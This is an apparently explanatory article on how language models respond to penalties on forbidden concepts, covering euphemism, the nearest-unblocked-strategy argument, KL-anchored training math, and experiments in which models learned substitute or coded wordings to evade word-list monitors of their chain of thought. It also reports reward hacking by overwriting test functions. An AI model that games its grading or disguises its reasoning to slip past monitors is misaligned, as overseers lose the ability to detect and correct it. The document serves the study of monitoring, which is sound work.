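# Euphemism, Code Words and Semantic Drift Under Concept-Level Output Constraints

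## Blocking a concept versus blocking its wording

A concept-level output constraint is a rule, filter or penalty meant to stop a system from expressing a concept, whatever words the system uses. Developers apply such constraints to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They may want to keep violent or confidential material out of the answers, make the model's reasoning presentable to customers, or get rid of an irritating habit of speech.

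People who are not allowed to name something often use euphemisms, which are milder or more indirect expressions for things that are risky to name, or code words, which carry the blocked meaning only for those who know the convention. Language models learn from human text, so constraining them also raises the question of whether the content disappears or returns in a form the constraint doesn't catch.

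Suppose a shop runs a sales assistant on a language model and forbids it to convey that a certain blender is faulty because its motor overheats after a few minutes. When customers ask whether to buy the blender, the assistant no longer writes "faulty" or "defective", but replies that it is "best for occasional use". Some customers gather that something is wrong with the machine, while others take the phrase as ordinary sales talk and buy it. The rule has changed the assistant's wording, but the message still reaches at least some customers.

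### Concept, expression and behaviour

The concept in this example is the idea that the blender is faulty. The expression is the wording that conveys it. The behaviour is what the assistant does because of it, such as steering anyone who cooks daily towards a different machine. A constraint can change one of these without changing the others. If the assistant stops using the word "faulty" but still steers people who cook daily away from the blender, only the expression has changed.

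Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, measured the gap between concept and expression. In their example, a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives may never write "knife" but still write about chopping and cutting boards. They took 17 concepts and 136 prompts, such as a request to describe an arctic environment, and compared the texts a model wrote with and without an added instruction not to mention a concept, such as a white bear. The instruction reduced the share of texts that named the concept from 10% to zero, but the texts written under it were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than those written without it. When the banned concept was self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

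The researchers also used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word). The probes detected the concept most strongly when the prompt asked for it, less strongly under a ban, and least when the prompt left it out. This is limited evidence, because an instruction not to mention white bears puts white bears into the prompt, and we would expect some trace of them inside the model. The shift in the texts was small, and, as Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge, a probe can find information that plays no part in producing the answer. The experiment does show that a count of forbidden words can fall to zero while other measures of the same concept stay above their baseline.

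### Where a constraint acts

Every constraint that checks text needs a monitor, meaning whatever checks for the blocked concept. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the related word "monitorability" for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitors differ a good deal in what they examine.

The simplest constraint is a word list. A program compares the text with a set of strings and blocks or reports any match. This takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it passes "best for occasional use". It can also block too much. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play the Italian edition of Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words. One card forbade the phrase *per la miseria*, roughly "what a misery". The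 filter treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as forbidden stems, and so blocked 2,171 of the model's tokens (the words and word fragments from which it builds text), many of them unrelated to the phrase.

A developer can instead state the rule in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. OpenAI did this in 2026 for Codex, its programming tool, after its models kept using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The instruction, quoted in PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* (2026), tells the model not to mention six named creatures, or any other animals or creatures, unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. Including all other creatures makes this a rule about a concept, since a list of six names would still have allowed imps and pixies.

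Other monitors try to assess meaning. A classifier is a program trained to sort texts into categories. A model acting as judge is a second language model that receives the text and a description of what to look for, then returns a verdict or a score. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one advanced AI agent reviews both the actions and the reasoning text of another. A judge might well flag "best for occasional use" if its instructions are broad enough and it has the information about the motor. A probe examines the model's activations instead of its wording. It might detect the idea of a fault behind an innocent sentence, but Ramnauth and Scassellati's results suggest that it might also fire on a model that is complying with the rule.

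The point at which a constraint acts affects how much meaning survives. Candussio and colleagues compared three ways of keeping forbidden words out of descriptions written for the game Taboo. With no rule, 34% of descriptions by a small model, Gemma 3 4B, were free of forbidden words. This rose to 91% with an instruction in the prompt, 98.5% when the tokens were blocked in advance, and only about 56% when the model's internal activations were pushed away from the forbidden concepts. People then tried to guess the target word from descriptions by the models in the study. They succeeded with 38% of the descriptions written under token blocking, 31% under the internal intervention and 23% under instruction. Token blocking therefore controlled wording most strictly and also preserved the most meaning. The researchers suggest that blocking forces a model into more precise paraphrases, while an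 instructed model becomes cautious and vague. The guessing test was small, with eight people and 80 cards, and it shows how much meaning word-blocking lets through when the model is trying to convey the target, as Taboo requires.

### Constraints during training

A monitor can run while people use the model, stopping or replacing texts without changing the model. It can also run during training, where its verdicts are used to change the model.

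The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers to a task, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The policy is how the model currently selects its output. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A penalty is an amount that the scoring procedure subtracts from the reward when a monitor fires.

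Many penalties apply to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Models solve many problems better when they write out the steps, and developers read those steps for signs of trouble. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, give the basic form of the reward in such a set-up:

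r = r_task − p_CoT

Here r_task is the reward for solving the task and p_CoT is the penalty for forbidden strings in the chain of thought. In the multiplication experiment, a correct answer in the right format earned 1, and the penalty was 1 − e^(−0.2n), where n is a weighted count of the forbidden strings. A correct answer whose reasoning contained five strings of full weight earned about 0.37, compared with 1 if it contained none. The formula has no term for how the model reached the answer, so a correct answer earns the full reward if the same reasoning is reworded to avoid the forbidden strings. Such rewording is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy, the smallest change that avoids triggering the monitor.

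Penalties can also target behavior. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass the tests by overwriting the function that ran them. Exploiting a flaw in a task or its grading to get high reward, instead of doing what was intended, is called reward hacking. When they simply subtracted a penalty each time a judge or a probe fired, most training runs still ended in reward hacking.

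### What can become of the blocked content

Removal means that the blocked content and the behaviour it served both stop. Disguise means that the monitor stops firing but the model still conveys the content or continues the behaviour. Disguise takes several forms, and a model can also stop producing informative text altogether.

| Outcome | In the blender example |
|---|---|
| Removal | The assistant neither hints at a fault nor lets the fault affect its recommendations. |
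| Substitution | An unblocked expression does the work of "faulty": a euphemism, or a code word that only the staff understand. |
| Implicature | Asked about the motor, the assistant praises the colour and the lid, and the customer draws the conclusion. |
| Hidden code | The reply looks like plain praise, but a pattern in it carries the warning to a reader who has the key. |
| Internal computation | The reasoning text never mentions the fault, yet the recommendation still depends on it. |
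| Empty text | The reasoning text shrinks to nothing or to filler. The recommendation may or may not change. |

The rows overlap. For example, "Best for occasional use" is a euphemism that works by implicature, since the customer infers an unstated fault.

Penalizing a behavior can remove it. *HACKTRACE* (2026), another study of cheating on programming problems, subtracted a monitor's score from the reward during training. Only strong penalties suppressed the cheating. Under each of two monitor penalties, 16–17% of attempts were honest solutions that also passed a hidden check, compared with 3–6% in ordinary training, so honest work had replaced at least some of the cheating. The model evaded a penalty based only on word statistics.

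For reasoning text, the main distinction is whether the model uses the particular tokens in its chain of thought to solve the task. If it does, Skaf and colleagues call the chain of thought load-bearing. They call it obfuscated when a given monitor cannot detect the reasoning in it, and they stress that this always depends on the monitor, since a stronger one may easily detect what a word list misses. They use "steganographic" for text that is both load-bearing and obfuscated.

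Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, define steganography more strictly, as hiding a message in text that appears to an observer to carry no hidden message. They separate three abilities. In steganographic messaging, a model conceals information it already has inside innocuous text. In encoded reasoning, a model works through a problem in a form that is hard to read but not disguised as innocuous text. Steganographic reasoning combines the two, so that the model works through one problem in text that seems to be about another. Nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Skaf and colleagues' finding does not meet this stricter definition, because anyone who looked could see that the text was still about the original problem.

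A model can also reason in its internal computations without expressing that reasoning in its tokens. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) calls this internalised reasoning. It distinguishes this from post-hoc reasoning, where the model settles on its answer before, or early in, the written steps, and the steps merely justify it. Penalising post-hoc text can change the justification without changing the decision.

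Models are getting better at reasoning without written steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction in the underlying model and to some architecture changes. These findings show that models can more easily keep reasoning out of the text, but not that a penalty causes them to do so.

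The easiest way for a model to avoid a penalty for forbidden words in its reasoning is to write no reasoning at all. Skaf and colleagues guarded against this in their multiplication and coin-flip experiments by taking 2 points off any response of 30 tokens or fewer, which was more than a correct answer could earn.

### Selection and intent

"Disguise" here describes an outcome and doesn't imply that anybody is hiding something. If the shop trains its assistant with a penalty for mentioning faults, some of the thousands of sampled replies might contain "faulty" and others "best for occasional use". The replies with "best for occasional use" score higher, so training makes them more common. This can happen without the assistant representing the monitor or aiming to deceive it.

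*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the general claim that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever patterns of computation lead to rewarded behaviour. It uses "motivation" as a way to predict a model's outputs from its inputs, without claiming that anything like a motive exists inside the model.

Training can spread a wording that nobody intended to encourage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins largely to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The habit then appeared in answers without the Nerdy setting too. A penalty also works by selection, favouring whatever wording the monitor does not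 flag.

A claim of intent to deceive requires further evidence that the system represents the monitor, or the people behind it, and chooses its wording to mislead them. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI deception has often used the language of intent without such evidence. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers read sentences into gestures they had unknowingly prompted. In one of their examples, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and treated the resulting wrong answers as a warning about models that hide their abilities, though obedience would explain the same result. Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions that could rule out such explanations. They do not claim that deliberate deception by AI is impossible, and their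 review covers only work up to mid-2025.

Most of the evidence on penalised wording shows only that training selects for wording that avoids the penalty. It does not rule out intent, because training would also reinforce a model that tracked its monitor and wrote accordingly. A monitor that has stopped firing is consistent with either explanation. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to vary the information available to the model about the monitor, keep the task and instructions the same, and check whether the wording changes as a result.

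## Why a penalty can favour a nearby wording over a change of behaviour

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the general argument in the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose a search finds that X does best, and the designers add a penalty meant to cover everything like X. The next-best option may then be something very similar to X that falls just outside the penalty.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI built to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. As they patch each new option, it moves from cocaine to a new drug not on any list, then to paying humans to hand out heroin, then to an advertising campaign. Every patch seems to work until the AI can consider more options. After the last patch it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the programmers discover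 what they missed only when the AI is too capable for them to edit.

### The premises

Yudkowsky expects this pattern only where there is a search, so that whatever made X attractive can make a neighbour of X attractive too. If heroin scores well because it produces happiness, cocaine scores well for the same reason.

The search also has to take place in a rich domain, meaning one with too many options near X for the designers to describe them all. Noughts and crosses isn't rich, because if a program is barred from the centre, no other square works almost like it, and anyone can confirm this by checking the whole board. Chemistry and language are rich. A writer, for example, can nearly always find another way to say something.

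The final condition is that the designers cannot define exactly what they want. A chess program can have a complete definition of winning, so nobody needs to correct its criteria for good play move by move. Most things people care about have no such definition. "Poisonous" is one word, but it covers a very complicated set of molecules, and Yudkowsky doubts that a few labelled examples could teach a system which molecules belong in it.

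He finds the same pattern in business, where companies often respond to a ban on a profitable practice by switching to a close variant that obeys the letter of the law. He grants that people are a poor analogy for algorithms. He concludes that an AI should choose from strategies its designers have approved, rather than from everything they haven't yet banned.

In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted most of this but thought it counted only against systems that maximise an explicit goal with makeshift penalties attached, which he doubted anyone would build. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would involve the same sort of maximising. Developers have since trained language models on rewards of roughly this form, so the argument applies at least to the training process, whether or not the finished model pursues explicit goals.

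### Patches as examples

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, looked for a solution to this problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its programmers add the patch "don't break any white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one. They add a patch for blue vases, then red, then mauve-turquoise. The robot was rushing because rushing scored well, and rushing still scores well after each patch.

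Armstrong proposed treating the patches as examples from which the robot learns what its programmers are trying to prevent. Even the white-vase patch needs some of this learning, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. He hoped the learning could go much further, so that a system given patches such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" might work out that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether any number of examples could teach it to generalise that far, and whether it might learn to manipulate people instead.

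One commenter was optimistic, because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another pointed out that the simplest rule may be wrong. For example, if people deliver the reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits the data very well. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

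Armstrong's hope now has some indirect support. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and OpenAI reports that the improvements extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure. However, they trained towards good behaviour, while Armstrong asked about generalising from prohibitions.

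A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gave a historical example of patching. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko helped design fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each side to keep some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko generated a plan to use warships as tenders and swap them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

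### The optimum of anchored training

We can make the argument precise for language models. Let r(y) be the reward for an output y, defined as before as the task reward minus any monitor penalty.

Training rarely maximises this quantity alone. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy would then put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on a few texts tied for the top, and the model would lose its fluency and variety. The usual remedy is to anchor the model to its starting policy, π0, by charging it for moving away. Training then maximises

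average r(y) under π − β · KL(π, π0)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from the starting policy π0. It is the sum, over all outputs y, of π(y) · log(π(y)/π0(y)). The larger β is, the more heavily any departure from π0 is penalised.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* gives a short derivation of the best policy under this objective. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a term λ for that condition. We then take the derivative with respect to each π(y) and set it to zero:

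r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π0(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every output. Taking exponentials turns c into a constant factor, so

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we compute the right-hand side for every output and divide by the total. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this optimum is unique and notes that control theorists found the same form years before language-model researchers did. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that the result holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

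GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to compare any two outputs:

log(π*(y1)/π*(y2)) = log(π0(y1)/π0(y2)) + (r(y1) − r(y2))/β

The relative probability of two outputs therefore depends only on their initial probabilities and their rewards. A penalty on a third output doesn't change it.

### A worked example

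In a simple example, a model writes out its reasoning and then a program. It can cheat by exploiting a flaw in the tests, which always earns a reward of 1, or solve the problem honestly, which succeeds 40% of the time for an average reward of 0.4. When it cheats, its reasoning may name the plan openly, use a common synonym, or use an arbitrary code word. The starting probabilities are 0.60 for cheating named openly, 0.05 for cheating under the synonym, 0.0001 for cheating under the code word and 0.3499 for honest work. A monitor subtracts 1 from the reward whenever it recognises a wording as a reference to cheating.

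With β = 0.2 and a penalty only on the open wording, its reward is 0 and its weight is 0.60 × exp(0) = 0.60. The synonym has weight 0.05 × exp(5) ≈ 7.42, the code word 0.0001 × exp(5) ≈ 0.015, and honest work 0.3499 × exp(2) ≈ 2.59. The total is about 10.62, so the synonym's share is 7.42/10.62, or 70%. The table gives the other cases, calculated the same way.

| Anchor | Wordings with a penalty | Cheating, named openly | Cheating, synonym | Cheating, code word | Honest work |
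|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 60% | 5% | 0.01% | 35% |
| β = 0.2 | None | 89.9% | 7.5% | 0.01% | 2.6% |
| β = 0.2 | Open | 5.6% | 69.9% | 0.14% | 24.3% |
| β = 0.2 | Open, synonym | 18.5% | 1.5% | 0.46% | 79.5% |
| β = 0.2 | All | 18.5% | 1.5% | under 0.01% | 79.9% |
| β = 0.05 | None | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| β = 0.05 | Open | under 0.01% | 99.8% | 0.20% | under 0.01% |
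| β = 0.05 | Open, synonym | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| β = 0.05 | All | 0.06% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 99.9% |

At β = 0.2, penalising only the open wording cuts open cheating from 90% to 6%, which would look like a success to anyone who checked only the monitor. Total cheating falls much less, from 97% to 76%.

Doubling the penalty on the open wording from 1 to 2 hardly helps, leaving the synonym with a 74% share and honest work with 26%. A heavier penalty on one phrase moves probability from that phrase to the other options in proportion to the probability they already had. If the monitor also catches the synonym, doubling both penalties raises honest work's share from 80% to 99%.

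### What the formula predicts

Familiar substitutes should appear before private codes. The synonym and the code word get the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value of 500 to 1 as long as the monitor misses both, whatever β is. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this for any two outputs with equal rewards. A developer who starts penalising a word should therefore look first for its ordinary synonyms. However, there may be thousands of possible code words, so their combined probability could be higher than that of any single one.

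Widening the ban can reduce cheating itself, not just change its wording. At β = 0.2, flagging the synonym as well raises honest work from 24% to 80%, because the only unflagged way left to cheat, the code word, is so unlikely at the start that its higher reward can't make up for it. At β = 0.05, the same step moves nearly everything to the code word.

Which outcome is more likely depends on β, the strength of the anchor. The code word and honest work are equally likely when the difference in their rewards, 0.6, equals β times the logarithm of 3,499, the ratio of their starting probabilities. This happens at β ≈ 0.074, and at lower values the code word is more likely than honest work. The corresponding value for the synonym is about 0.31. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in a small simulation with two good answers, a common one with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one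 with a reward of 1. According to the formula, the preference should switch at β ≈ 0.13, and the trained policy's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

Weak anchoring is harmful only if the monitor has a gap. When the monitor catches every wording in the example, the policy does honest work 99.9% of the time with the weaker anchor and 79.9% with the stronger one. A weak anchor lets the policy move to whichever option has the highest reward, which can be honest work.

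Developers have reasons to keep the anchor weak. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equally likely outputs more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. Values of β are comparable only where rewards use the same scale. In mathematics training, *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that raising β to 0.04 delayed training collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's proposed method. A theoretical study, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), concludes that anchoring preserves variety in a model that is already capable but can hold back a weak one.

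### When removal should win

The example was set up to favour disguise: the bad behaviour gets more reward than the honest one, the model has to say something about it, the monitor has gaps, and training finds them. If any of these conditions fails, the model is more likely to drop the behaviour, or the disguise takes another form.

**The task must reward the behaviour.** Korbak and colleagues consider a ban with no task reward, which gives forbidden texts probability zero and keeps all other texts in their original proportions. In our example, banning the open wording this way leaves honest work at 87% and the synonym at 12.5%. Adding the task reward at β = 0.2 raises the synonym to 74%. The ban is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the reward for cheating.

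A developer can also change the rewards directly. At β = 0.2, honest work overtakes the synonym once it earns more than about 0.61, which could happen if the model becomes better at programming. Repairing the tests so that cheating earns nothing has exactly the same result as a monitor that catches every wording, without requiring a list of wordings.

A phrase can also spread without the reward function favouring it. In a simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gave some actions a trait that the reward function ignored. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with the quality of the actions and less common when the correlation was negative. A new phrase that spreads under a penalty may therefore be a substitute for the blocked one, or it may just happen to occur in good answers.

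**The content must be needed.** A model may be able to cheat without mentioning it. If silent cheating had a starting probability of 0.01 and also earned a reward of 1, the equal-reward rule would make it 100 times as likely as the code word. The model would then disguise its cheating by staying silent about it, and there would be no new vocabulary to discover. Codes are more likely when the model needs its chain of thought to do the task, as it may in Skaf and colleagues' multiplication experiment. A penalty should simply remove a verbal habit that serves no purpose, because the model loses nothing by dropping it.

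Which wording a penalty favours also depends on who has to understand it. An arbitrary code word in a model's private reasoning only has to work for the model. If another reader must understand the word before the behaviour is rewarded, it gets less reward than a synonym until that reader has learned the convention.

A penalty can favour a nearby wording over a change of behaviour only if the monitor has gaps. Reflection, an AI company, found such a gap while training its Beam model to admit ignorance. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the reward originally had five levels, from a confident correct answer down to a plain wrong one, with credit for hedging in between. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection changed to three levels (1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer) and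 told the judge to count a hedged answer as declining. Confident errors then fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed roughly stable.

Another of Reflection's penalties succeeded. Training on tasks that required follow-up questions had left the model asking unnecessary ones elsewhere. Reflection added two graders, one penalising unneeded content and the other penalising withheld content, such as when the model asked for clarification instead of answering. Follow-up questions and clarifications became less common. The graders penalised both the habit and an obvious alternative to it, which is the kind of wider ban the formula favours.

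Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that anchoring fails as a defence when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. This danger does not arise in the four-option example because no option can earn more than 1.

### Why training may never reach the optimum

The formula describes where training would end if it found the best possible policy. A real model may be unable to represent that policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it cannot, a search with a very small β tends to collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring outputs. Real training also stops after a finite number of steps.

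According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a constant rate under one idealised form of training without an anchor. If that rate is the difference in reward, stopping after time t gives the same policy as an anchor of strength 1/t. In our example, with penalties on the open wording and later on the synonym, the synonym would need about 3.2 units of time to overtake honest work, and the code word would need about 13.6. Stopping early would therefore protect against code words as a strong anchor does.

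Ordinary training is even slower to pick up rare behaviour, because the model learns only from outputs it produces. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the update for each option is its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how much better it scores than the current average. If two options are equally rewarded, the one that starts out more likely gets larger updates, so its lead grows. Familiar substitutes would then do even better than the anchored formula predicts, because that formula only preserves their lead.

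Geodesic, a research group, also modelled a choice between honest work that succeeded on 80% of tasks and a hack that always succeeded. When the hack started out rare, the policy learned honest work first but moved to the hack with enough further training. An audit halfway through such a run could show honest behaviour that later training would undo. When the simulation used small random samples, the policy in some runs found the hack early by chance and settled on it, even from starting points that looked safe on average. Geodesic stresses that toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way.

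Reflection tested a related equation on real training runs. In this equation, the speed at which a behaviour spreads depends on its advantage and on π(1 − π), where π is the share of outputs that show it. This factor is about 0.05 for a behaviour in 5% of outputs and about 0.0001 for one in 0.01%, so with equal advantages the synonym in our example would begin to spread about 475 times as fast as the code word. Reflection fitted one learning constant on a single run, then predicted how much each component of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. The *Beam Model Technical Report* adds that the same constant, with measurements taken before training, predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink when the reward function changed.

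Training can reinforce a code only if the model happens to produce it, so the number of samples also matters. A wording with a probability of 0.0001 has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. Beam's main reinforcement-learning run generated over 100 million attempts at tasks, and the same wording would appear about 10,000 times if it could be used in all of them. Variety in the training tasks may also matter, since the toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training can make up for a low starting probability, at least for reasoning aimed at getting reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Applied to a monitor penalty, it could help show whether a new wording is spreading because it escapes detection.

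## What models do when particular words are penalised in training

Skaf and colleagues used the simplest kind of monitor, a word list, to penalise the chain of thought during training.

Much of the detail comes from an earlier research note by McCarthy, Georgiev and colleagues (2025), *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, whose results went into the paper. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on tasks that required it to write out its steps, and penalised the most important strings in those steps. They never asked the model to use a code, so any change in wording had to come from the training.

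### Multiplication, logic and coins

In the multiplication task, the model normally breaks a product into smaller ones and puts an asterisk between the factors. In the logic task, it draws conclusions about invented creatures with names like "tumpus". In the coin task, it tracks a coin through a series of flips and gives the side facing up at the end.

| Task | Forbidden strings | What the model wrote instead |
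|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, first run | The asterisk | "times" |
| Multiplication, second run | The asterisk, "x", "mult", "times", "and", "by", "prod" | The typesetting command for a centred dot |
| Multiplication, third run | About 70 ways of expressing multiplication | A different character that looks like an asterisk |
| Logic | "tumpus", "tumpuses" | "tumpsus" |
| Coin | "Heads", "Tails", "H", "T" | Pairs of other letters, such as S and D |

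McCarthy and colleagues applied the three multiplication bans in separate training runs and describe the three as representative of a larger number. They got the list of 70 strings by asking ChatGPT for synonyms. The list covered the ordinary ways of writing multiplication, but the model still found a character that wasn't on it. The order of the substitutes fits the anchored-optimum prediction that familiar wordings appear before private codes, although three runs are too few to confirm it.

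All the substitutes in the multiplication and logic tasks, such as "times" and "tumpsus", have meanings that any reader can recognise. McCarthy and colleagues conclude that a model trained against a weak monitor may tend to find substitutes of this kind before it learns a real code.

The coin task is different because heads and tails have no everyday synonyms. The model wrote S for heads and D for tails in several runs, P and D in one, and R and L in another. In one run it used characters that look like H and T but are stored by a computer as different symbols.

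Some of these letters may be less arbitrary than they seem. A commenter on the research note suggested that S and D might stand for "same" and "different". If every problem starts with heads up, "same side as at the start" and "heads" always agree, so we can't tell from the text which one S means. R and L might come from "right" and "left", another pair of opposites.

### Names that were never penalised

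The multiplication and coin experiments tested the model on the same strings it had seen in training, while the story task tested whether a model would extend the substitution to new strings. The strings forbidden in the reasoning were names, and Skaf and colleagues kept some of them out of the training for testing. They repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run.

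The model learned to replace the penalised names in its reasoning. It also replaced the held-out names, which had never been penalised. Skaf and colleagues describe this as a general encoding scheme for all members of the class.

Stuart Armstrong had hoped that a system could learn from a few patches what its programmers were trying to prevent. The model in the story task did generalise from examples, but it treated the penalty as covering all names and substituted other ways of referring to the characters.

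A developer who penalises a list of words will often test the model on related words that weren't on the list. If those words have disappeared too, the developer may conclude that the model has dropped the whole topic. That conclusion would have been wrong in the story task, where the model also replaced the held-out names with substitutes.

### Testing whether the model uses the letters

The coin result counts as coded reasoning only if the model relies on the letters to reach its answer, and it may not. Schulz and colleagues note that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can in principle track a two-way state like this without writing down intermediate steps. They also found that the large models they tested solved nearly all such problems with no written reasoning. A model with three billion parameters may not be able to do this, but that needs to be tested.

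McCarthy and colleagues studied a model that wrote its reasoning steps with three letters. L appeared to mean tails, R to mean heads, and S to mean that the coin was on the same side as before. To check this, they wrote the beginning of the model's answer themselves using these letters, let the model continue, and measured its accuracy over 320 samples.

| Start of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
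| Nothing inserted | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" with no letter | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" followed by R | 56% |
| "Flip 1:" followed by L | 55% |
| "Flip 1:" followed by S | 50% |

The second row is the control. Accuracy stayed at 98% when the researchers supplied the opening words without a letter, so the interruption alone did not reduce it.

The inserted letter is fixed, so it is right for only some of the problems. Suppose it is right for half of them. A model that ignored the letter would still score 98%, and one that always followed it would score about 50%. If the model follows a wrong letter a fraction q of the time, its accuracy is about 0.98 − 0.48q. On these assumptions, a score of 55–56% means the model followed a wrong letter about nine times out of ten (q ≈ 0.9). The differences between 50%, 55% and 56% are small enough to be chance in samples of this size.

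A model that was thrown off by the unexpected letter and started guessing would also score about 50%, because the question has only two answers, so accuracy alone can't distinguish guessing from carrying the error forward. McCarthy and colleagues read some of the continuations and report that the model seemed to continue from the inserted letter as though it were correct. Comparing accuracy on problems where the letter was right with accuracy on those where it was wrong would give a firmer answer, because a model that was using the letter should still score about 98% when the letter was right.

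Schulz and colleagues ran a finer version of this test on models they had trained to record a running calculation inside other text. They changed one recorded value and examined every value that followed. Beyond the first three or four positions, none of the models returned to the true sequence. Some carried the false value forward, while others produced values that fitted neither the true sequence nor the altered one. A two-way accuracy score would not distinguish these reactions.

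They caution that a planted error puts the model in a situation it never met in training, which is also true of the coin experiment. The test shows whether the model follows the text or its internal computation when the two disagree, but not how much it relies on the text when they agree. Even so, a fall from 98% to near chance after a change of one letter is hard to explain if the model wasn't using the letters.

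### Why the coin code was hard to learn

Most attempts to produce a code failed. When McCarthy and colleagues repeated the coin experiment with their final settings and three random seeds, only one run ended with both high accuracy and few forbidden strings.

The hard part for the model was finding a substitute. When the researchers told it to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, it learned quickly every time. The more ready-made solutions they added to the training examples, the faster it learned. In the runs that succeeded, the reward often stayed flat for a while and then rose steeply, as we would expect if the model had to find a substitute by chance before training could strengthen it.

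McCarthy and colleagues were surprised by this because a model that writes "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T" needs to change only one letter to get a higher reward. But training had made the model's answers almost identical from one attempt to the next, so other letters rarely appeared.

The researchers therefore tried to keep the outputs varied by raising the weight of a training term that rewards variety from 0.001 to 0.02, and by starting from a model already trained to follow instructions instead of a base model. They did not test which of these changes made the difference.

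They also phased the penalty in. For the first 10 training steps the model earned reward only for correct answers. Then "Heads" and "Tails" began to cost it points, and after 20 steps "H" and "T" did too. The penalty had the same form as the one for multiplication, with a smaller constant:

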